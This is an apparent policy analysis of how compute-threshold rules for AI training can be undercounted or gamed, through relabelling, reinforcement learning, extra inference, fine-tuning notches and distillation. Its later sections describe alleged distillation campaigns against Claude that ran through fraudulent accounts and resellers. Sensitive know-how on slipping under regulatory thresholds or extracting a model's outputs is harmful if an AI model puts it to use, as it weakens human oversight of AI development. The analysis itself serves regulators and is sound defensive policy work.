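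However, the same rule can delay a developer's duties. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025, and this grace period covers all later versions. The help desk acknowledges that the grace period may still apply to a release "happening now". A model that looks new to the public can therefore be temporarily exempt because its pre-training run is old.

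The draft would have limited this by treating a provider's own modification as a separate model if it used more than about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and significantly changed the systemic risk. The Commission explains that a good boundary between versions is currently hard to draw, and that it chose the simpler rule for legal certainty. Outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model. The same leniency about modifications would be more serious in a halt, because developers could keep improving any model they had started early enough.

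An inspector with access to a whole cluster could look for relabelling by adding up all the computation its chips did and asking the developer to account for each part. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Monitoring can show how much compute the developer has not explained, and people who worked on the runs can say what it was for.

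### Counting everything upstream

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, are concerned that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes. They want standards that reduce gaming without discouraging developers from managing risk. Under their approach, a developer would also count upstream compute, including the compute used to train a teacher model, so moving work from the final model to the models that helped produce it would not lower the reported total.

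Counting upstream compute is a considerable burden because a developer may not know how much compute trained another company's model, and public estimates are rough. It also adds the same teacher's compute to the total of every student. If a university group trained a small model with 10²¹ operations on the outputs of a teacher that took 2 × 10²⁵, the group's model would count as slightly more than 2 × 10²⁵ and would exceed the EU threshold even if it could do very little.

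Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend a less sweeping "inclusionary-by-default" rule. Developers would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, except what meets clear criteria for exclusion. This mostly requires a developer to keep records of its own work. The regulator's main burden is writing the exclusions and revising them as methods change. The study's focus on deployed models would need to change for a halt, for the same reason that the research exemption would.

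The paper acknowledges that synthetic data, self-play (in which a model learns by competing with itself) and frequent updates have made it harder to say where training begins and ends. Apart from DeepSeek, developers of reasoning models have shared little about how they divide their compute, so some of the paper's guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with company staff.

### One programme under three methods

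The following hypothetical programme shows how much the methods can differ. A company trains a teacher model, uses it to generate private data, trains a student model on that data and improves the student with reinforcement learning, for which it also trains a reward model. The SB 53 column is based on a narrow reading of "training run", so it excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data.

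| Step | Operations | EU guidelines | SB 53, read narrowly | Upstream method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 2 × 10²⁵ | – | – | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Generate private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | – | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Train the student | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Train the reward model | 1 × 10²⁴ | – | – | 1 × 10²⁴ |
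| Total for the student | | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.05 × 10²⁵ |

The upstream total is 3.2 times the EU total, and the student is over 10²⁵ by the upstream total but under it by the EU total. Any undercount would also depend on how capable the student turned out to be, so the ratio alone does not measure it.

Under the EU method, the company has 5 × 10²³ operations left before it reaches the threshold. If it later uses 6 × 10²³ operations for more reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁵ and it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Before it reaches the threshold, it would not normally have to notify anyone about the student, so the Commission would have no declaration to check.

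The 30% margin makes this less certain. If a company estimates 9.5 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.65 × 10²⁴ to 1.235 × 10²⁵. The company could therefore make an acceptable estimate, file nothing and still have exceeded the threshold.

Training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU threshold on its own. If the company puts the teacher on the European market, it must notify the Commission and assess the teacher's risks. The teacher's status is less clear if the company keeps it in-house. Generating training data for a commercial student might count as a process essential to a product, but the Commission's examples do not include this case.

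Leaving the teacher out of the student's total would matter less if training above a ceiling of 10²⁵ were banned, because training a teacher above the ceiling would already be illegal. The gap would remain for teachers trained before the ceiling took effect or by somebody outside the agreement. The EU method would let developers keep using these models as teachers as long as generating the data and training the student stayed within the limit, whereas the upstream method would put any student of such a model over the ceiling, making it illegal to train.

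## Post-training and run-time computation

The three counting methods differ in which operations they include, but all of them weight the included operations equally. Developers of reasoning models get far more capability from some operations than from others. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and none of the methods counts that computation.

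### How reinforcement learning improves reasoning

Developers train models to reason using problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises and coding tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and the program marks each one right or wrong. The developer then adjusts the parameters so that steps from successful attempts become more likely and steps from failed ones less likely.

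Training a model takes the usual six operations per parameter for each token, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates that generating a token takes about two. Reinforcement learning both generates and trains on every rollout token, so it takes about eight operations per parameter where pre-training takes six. Any advantage it has over pre-training therefore has to come from what the model learns.

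Pre-training spreads compute over all kinds of text and has steeply diminishing returns. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, so 10% more compute cuts the loss by only about 1.4%. Reinforcement learning instead concentrates compute on problems the developer cares about, and it starts with a model that already has much of the relevant knowledge.

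In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter illustrated the difference with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning model o1-high scored 77% and 95%. They thought the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. But OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from inference, because o1-high reasons at length before it answers.

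DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 American maths competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimated that those steps used a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which comes to roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. Under the EU's method, this would have raised the total from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁴, still far below the threshold.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. This matters for a halt because a ceiling on pre-training still limits what a model can do if reinforcement learning only improves reliability. If it creates new abilities, developers can go well beyond what the pre-trained model could do.

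In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small chess models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, the models mostly became more likely to choose correct moves they already preferred. On hard puzzles, they sometimes found correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but they also learned wrong ones. When the larger models had 16 tries at each puzzle, reinforcement learning barely improved their success rate, which suggests that they already had much of the ability.

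The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a different result for a large coding model. The model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning, and Cursor concluded that the training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. Cursor was assessing its own product, and the chess models were tiny by comparison, so neither result is conclusive for the largest models.

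### Whether the returns have held

Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same amount to a model's score, at least over the range they had the resources to test. If this holds for large models, it explains why the early gains seemed to need so little compute. Raising reinforcement-learning compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute uses an extra 9% of pre-training compute. The next tenfold increase uses another 90% for roughly the same gain.

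They also found that models with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning. The two kinds of compute therefore complement each other, and a ceiling on pre-training would also hold back later training. The best split depended on total compute. For a 20-million-parameter chess model, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

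Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. The figures published in 2026 vary widely:

- *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a measured figure for the whole process of building a family of language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total, leaving out data that the developers generated separately beforehand.
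- Cursor says that 85% of the compute budget for its Composer 2.5 model went to further training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor added more than five times as much compute as Moonshot had used.
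- The industry analysts SemiAnalysis claim in SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. On this account, 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The 17% is a share of chip time, and chips run further below their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes 5–20% of peak speed for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. If the chips ran half as fast during reinforcement learning, 17% of the hours would be about 9% of the operations. The 85% includes ordinary pre-training on code. Neither figure shows how the largest developers divide their compute.

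Cursor's Composer models are the best public evidence that post-training still improves models. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs in several programming languages, and Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% two months later. *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that both models started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and that the newer one trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The improvement is much smaller than the one from GPT-4o to o1, which is consistent with diminishing returns. It also concerns only coding, and Cursor has not published the number of operations.

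Cursor's starting point is a worry for rule-makers because it was a model that anyone can download. Without a large pre-training run of its own, the company roughly matched the coding scores of leading models of the time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.3% at their highest settings. A halt that banned only new pre-training runs would still allow this.

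### Exchanging training for inference

A finished model can use more compute per question in several ways. It can reason for longer, take more steps with tools, or write many answers and submit the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute this can replace. They count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

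- For most tasks, 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference compute save about 2 orders of magnitude in training. After that, performance usually levels off.
- In mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more inference save 3 to 4 in training.

Extra attempts at run time probably bring larger gains in mathematics and coding, because a program can often check the answers and so easily find the best of a million attempts. On one maths benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute.

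Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a developer trains a model with 10²⁴. At a typical ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have about 90 billion parameters and would use about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. Pistillo and Villalobos give a similar figure, 10¹¹, as the normal inference compute "per request", but that figure fits a single token much better. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

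The cost estimate below uses the formula in Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute*, which divides the number of operations by the speed a chip achieves and multiplies the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rental price. The estimate assumes an Nvidia H800 that reaches 10% of its peak speed and rents for an illustrative $2 an hour.

| Inference per answer | Chip time | Cost per answer | Performs like a model trained with |
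|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 seconds | $0.001 | 10²⁴ |
| 100 to 1,000 times as much | 3 to 30 minutes | $0.10 to $1 | 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 to 1 million times as much (mathematics and coding) | 2 to 21 days | $100 to $1,000 | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |

In the second row, the model performs as if its developer had exceeded the threshold tenfold, but the rule counts only a tenth of the threshold, so it undercounts by a factor of 100. In mathematics and coding, that factor could reach 10,000.

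The developer avoids a large training bill. At the same rental price and 25% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million, and a run of 10²⁴ about $2 million. But if every answer cost an extra dollar, the developer would lose the saving after about 220 million answers, which a popular chatbot would soon reach. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that this may make the technique uneconomic. But someone who wants a few thousand answers to very hard questions, for example to find weaknesses in software, would pay only a few thousand dollars. A halt is meant to prevent catastrophes, so this use matters more than the chatbot.

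The estimates go back to a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, done before reasoning models were common. A model that already reasons at length has used up some of the available gain, so the table is best read as an upper estimate for current reasoning models. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that the exchange rate varies by task.

Using run-time computation in place of training will probably get cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is approaching its limits and that further progress will depend on ever more expensive inference. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that models need a lot of inference when they first manage harder tasks, but points out that the cost of any fixed capability then falls fast. Rule-makers should therefore not rely on cost to deter people from doing this.

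### Tools that add capability without training

Software around a model, often called scaffolding, can let it search the web, run code, keep notes and divide a long job into steps. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude model to external tools and databases to make a much better coding assistant. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools than without them. The tools did not change the amount of training compute, so a regulator who tracked only training compute would not see the improvement.

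Scaffolding is ordinary software that a small team can write, and a compute inspector would have no reason to look at it. Customers would notice the improvement, as would anyone who tested the model with its tools. Some developers now train the model and the scaffolding together. Cursor, for example, trains its models inside the software its customers use, so that the models learn to work with those tools. A compute count includes that training but not later changes to the software.

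### The 15% rule

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on specially chosen data, and rule-makers have to decide how much of its compute to count. The EU counts all of a developer's own fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one run or several. They proposed this for the now rescinded US executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

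They wanted to find the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. In the Chinchilla data, the loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for an improvement of 2%. With C as the original compute and C′ as the new total,

(C′ / C)^(−0.15) = 0.98, so C′ / C = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. A 15% threshold makes the rule easy to administer because fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. A regulator could ignore nearly all of the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models that Hugging Face listed at the end of 2024. At the scale of the US threshold, 15% would cost about $15 million, so only large organisations would have to report.

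The calculation measures the effect of more pre-training, but reinforcement learning has a much larger effect per operation. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, o1 took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, so the 15% rule would have excluded all of the added compute behind one of the largest known jumps in reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that fine-tuning rarely changes general capabilities, but they also cite work in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks.

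The rule also creates a new notch. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the threshold is 10²⁵. If it adds 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations of fine-tuning (14.4%), none of them count, and the official total stays at 9 × 10²⁴ although the true total is 1.03 × 10²⁵. If it adds 1.4 × 10²⁴, all of them count and the model is over the threshold. The developer can hide only a small number of operations this way, but it would use them where they add the most capability.

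A relative allowance also gives the largest models the most additional computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, 15% is 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Scher and colleagues would allow for training a new model. A fixed allowance, like the 10²² operations in their draft, would suit a halt better.

### A separate ceiling on post-training

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate trigger for fine-tuning. It would have covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million, but Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this applied only if the original model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could have fine-tuned a model trained with 10²⁵ operations without meeting the trigger.

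The ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²³ operations for any further training of an existing model, has no such condition. It would have stopped R1-Zero's reinforcement learning after about a sixth of the compute it used. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, a developer that stops at a sixth loses only about 80% of the gain from one tenfold increase, so the ceiling would slow improvement but not prevent it. Applying the ceiling to models from before the halt still makes sense, because those with the most pre-training are likely to gain the most from each further operation.

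A separate ceiling for post-training requires a clear line between pre-training and post-training, and developers may stop separating the two. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* compares the usual sequence of stages with a unified method that combines them. If a rule set a high ceiling for pre-training and a low one for post-training, a developer using such a method could argue that all of its training was pre-training. Scher and colleagues largely avoid this problem for older models because their post-training ceiling covers any later training, whatever the technique.

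Inspectors would also need to know what the total contains. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026), which studies models for robots, notes that a single figure for post-training does not show how much of it went to generating rollouts, updating the model or scoring its answers. In the reasoning models that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* covers, generating rollouts took more chip time than any other part of reinforcement learning. A ceiling that counted only parameter updates would miss most of that work.

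Developers can provide this breakdown. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the Thomson 1 models, lists the training compute for each stage, calculated with the EU's hardware method. It includes the 32 chips that ran a separate model to score answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. The EU's annex does not make clear whether this compute counts. A halt rule could require all developers to report in the same format.

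### Obligations on inference

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. In the example above, the developer's 10²⁴ model would count as 10²⁶ once it used a thousand times the normal inference. (In their own example, they describe an increase in inference from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) However, users often decide how much inference to use, and they can do so long after training, when a halt on training would come too late. The same model could also be over the threshold for one question and under it for the next.

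Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, the rescinded US order and the UK's emerging rules and found that none attaches duties to inference. It then assessed twenty mechanisms that could support such duties, relying mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial basis exists now | 15 | Counting tokens per request, identifying customers, rate limits, suspending access |
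| About 2 to 3 years | 2 | Classifying workloads, certifying that a model ran in secure hardware |
| About 5 to 10 years | 2 | Cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring power use per request |

These ratings show only that companies already use the underlying technology, often for billing. Ansari assigned them himself, and a second rater checked seven, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

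He also rated how well each mechanism would withstand people trying to defeat it. Against an unsophisticated user, 13 of the 20 were adequate. Against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, three gave partial protection and the other 17 failed, because such a state is not subject to anyone else's billing system or rate limits. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls outside the model may survive.

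It is therefore feasible to require companies that sell access to models to count tokens and identify customers. A regulator could then ask who had bought a thousand times the normal amount of inference for a single question. But these records would make a poor trigger for a halt, because the half-hour of chip time in the example is no more than an ordinary coding agent might use on a long task. Ansari adds that any mechanism that uses compute to detect dangerous use will weaken as models become more efficient.

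In a halt between states, the only remedy that doesn't require monitoring inference is a lower training ceiling. If extra inference compute can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, a rule meant to prevent the capabilities of a 10²⁵ FLOP model would have to cap training at 10²³ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos found that hundreds of models were already above that level at the end of 2024, and anyone with those models' weights can increase the inference compute at any time.

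## Distillation and reuse of existing models

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model, and it usually needs fewer operations than it would to reach the same level from ordinary data. Epoch AI points out that the result depends on the compute used to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. The EU does not count the teacher's training compute, and a rule that counts only the student's own run also omits the compute used to produce the outputs.

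### What the student learns from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, with the rest spread over everything else. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can train the student to match all of these probabilities. A common measure of the mismatch is

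L = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is zero only when the two agree completely.

A developer that has only the teacher's text sees the answer "Canberra" but not the probability the teacher gave to "Sydney". The text is still useful because the teacher can write out worked solutions, clean up poor data or grade the student's answers.

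Whether a student model trains on the teacher's full probabilities or on text the teacher generates, the teacher has already done part of the work. Full probabilities give the student more information per token, so it needs fewer tokens. With generated text, the teacher uses compute to find a good answer and the student trains on the result. The student is also usually smaller, so each token takes less compute. Customers who pay for access to a model mostly get text, but its owner can always use the full probabilities, as can anyone else if the weights are public.

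### How much compute it saves

The most useful comparison is between a distilled model and an undistilled one that performs equally well. Pistillo and Villalobos made this comparison with data from MiniLLM, a 2023 method for distilling language models, and found that the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, an undercount factor of 2.5.

Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a student of the early language model BERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This result is more dramatic than the others but weaker evidence, because the last few per cent of performance usually take the most compute. An undistilled model that only matched DistilBERT might also have needed much less compute than BERT, so the 3% figure does not imply a 33-fold undercount.

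Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing existing models can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten. For distillation, they base this on students much smaller than their teachers, such as Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The estimate partly assumes that these students are as capable as their teachers, which is not necessarily true.

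Two related techniques in reinforcement learning give better support for the tenfold figure. In kickstarting, trained agents guide a new one while it learns the same task. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier agent's training to train its successor faster.

Model expansion reuses the weights themselves. A developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger one, adds new parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Among the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, the highest saving was 76%, on an image model. The same method saved 39% on a version of BERT and 60% on a small GPT model.

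| Technique | Saving | Compared with | Undercount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (MiniLLM data) | 60% | Undistilled models of equal performance | 2.5 |
| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer steps | An agent trained from scratch | About 10, if steps cost the same |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times | Matching the earlier agent | 10 to 15 |
| Reincarnation | 2 to 5 times | Surpassing the earlier agent | 2 to 5 |
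| Model expansion | 20–76% | Models trained from scratch | 1.25 to 4.2 |

All of these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the saving for frontier models could be quite different. A factor of 2.5 is the best-supported estimate for language models, and 10 is a cautious upper estimate.

More recently, Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in his newsletter Interconnects, described the gains from distillation as "very jagged". It says a developer without a full training pipeline for some capability can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the leader, but most distillation just helps to process existing data. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, a White House memo of April 2026 claimed only that distilled models match American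 ones on select benchmarks. A distilled model that does well on those benchmarks may still fall short of its teacher on other tasks.

Distillation can use very little data. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Qwen2.5-72B. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly a millionth of the compute originally used to train Qwen2.5-72B, too little for any compute threshold to detect.

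### When the developer owns the teacher

Under the EU's counting method, a company that trained a large teacher model before a ceiling took effect could keep using it to train students. If distillation multiplies effective compute by 2.5, each new student trained under a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations could perform like an undistilled model trained with up to 2.5 × 10²⁵.

A conditional halt gives developers who see the trigger approaching a reason to finish their largest teacher model first, since every later student model can learn from it. The rule would then encourage the training run it is supposed to prevent. Requiring a licence well below the trigger would at least show the regulator which developers were rushing to finish such a run.

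A developer may also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only a distilled student that stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model. Distilling from a larger in-house model is already normal practice. Meta, for example, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth.

Whether this evasion works depends on whether regulators check for models that nobody outside the company uses. The student's scores are only weak evidence of such a model. If the student scored like a model trained with ten times its declared compute, the gap would stand out even against an average estimation error of a factor of 2.2, but a 2.5-fold gap would not. The teacher's training run is easier to find because it needs thousands of chips and people to operate them.

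### When the teacher belongs to someone else

American companies made detailed allegations of this kind in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers. It attributed the campaigns to them using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

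Anthropic's later counts were much higher. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers a June letter to two US senators, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises a September report.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February |
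| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The rows cover different periods, and Alibaba's two periods overlap, so the counts cannot be added together. Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second. Its traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls on the chips they want.

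The US government backed the allegations. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

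The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. If the advisory is referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, that might explain some of the inconsistency, but not the stated dates.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

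American officials have mostly shared information and made threats. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and sanction foreign companies that extract key features of American models, according to the New Indian Express article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In July Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, Reuters reported.

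The exchange counts do not show how much the accused models improved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Anthropic itself says distillation at this scale requires advanced chips.

If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, training a 100-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take roughly 9 × 10²² operations, just under the 10²³ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of existing models. Exchanges in coding work can be much longer, which would push the total over the ceiling. Either way, the run would exceed the 10²² operations at which their draft requires prior approval, so inspectors would have access to the training data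 and could ask where it came from.

The compute used to generate the answers would be harder to find, because it was on the chips of whoever was serving Claude. An inspector who added up all the compute used on Alibaba's own clusters would miss it.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher would, at best, become a copy of it. A developer that used only distillation could therefore catch up with the frontier but would not advance it. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may come to depend on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

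Student models can do better when they learn from something besides the teacher. Reincarnated agents surpassed earlier agents with two to five times less compute because they kept learning from rewards. Anthropic says the Chinese companies similarly wanted some of Claude's output to create tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, which gave it a reward model it didn't have to train.

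A student may also learn from several teachers. The US agencies say that Chinese developers try to take the best capabilities of each American model. A student could then be stronger overall than any of its teachers without beating the best teacher at any particular task.

A third possibility uses the extra inference compute discussed earlier. A teacher can make a thousand attempts at a maths problem, a program can pick out the correct one, and the student can learn to produce that answer directly. The student may then beat its teacher when both get a single attempt. In a field where programs can check answers, a developer could repeat this to advance the frontier. The EU's method would count the compute for all thousand attempts, so this route uses more of the allowance than simple imitation.

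Distillation alone therefore mainly spreads capability, and most of any advance has to come from compute that a careful rule can count. That spread still matters for a halt, because if one model with dangerous abilities exists when training stops, distillation could cheaply give many other developers part of those abilities. Anthropic warns that the distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

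### Testing the repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a student model should fall under the rule whenever its teacher is over the threshold, no matter how little compute was used to train the student. This works well when one company owns both models, because its records show which model was used to train the other. When the teacher belongs to someone else, distillation is hard to prove, which was also the problem with New York's deleted clause.

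The rule also needs to limit how far a teacher's compute carries over to later models. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, and Cursor built its Composer models on the later Kimi K2.5. If a teacher's compute passed to every descendant, Cursor might have to count GPT-4o's compute even if it had never trained on GPT-4o's outputs. And because AI-written text is now common on the web, a rule with no minimum amount of such text could cover almost every new model.

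Their alternative is to divide the threshold by the expected saving in compute. For a tenfold saving, the EU's threshold would drop to 10²⁴ for models that use distillation. For model expansion, they suggest 5 × 10²⁴, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. The regulator would need to know only that the developer had used a teacher model, not how large it was. But a model that learned from 10,750 borrowed examples would have its threshold cut by the same factor of ten as one that learned everything from a teacher.

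Distillation is becoming standard practice among leading developers, so a halt could assume that everyone uses it and set one lower ceiling on training compute. To prevent what an undistilled 10²⁵ FLOP model can do, the ceiling would be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, and 10²⁴ FLOP if the factor is 10. Developers that do not distil would lose out, but nobody would have to prove which models had been distilled from which. The ceiling would have to be lower still to account for capabilities gained from extra inference.

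A halt that applies to training would already cover new teachers that stay in-house. For existing teachers, each developer would also have to list the models it holds above the ceiling and log large jobs that generate data with them. Outsiders could not detect these jobs from power use. With a 100-billion-parameter teacher, about 120 H100 chips running at 10% of their peak speed could generate as many tokens in a month as in the Alibaba calculation, and the work would look like serving customers.

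Limits on outputs help only when the distiller doesn't own the teacher model. The US agencies recommend that companies watch for unusual accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and has restricted a kind of request that could expose it, which forced some ordinary developers to update their software. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October that its safeguards had, in early results, cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, and that its filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

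If those percentages applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, far more than the Shanghai project used. Determined buyers also adapt. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A distiller can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct access (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

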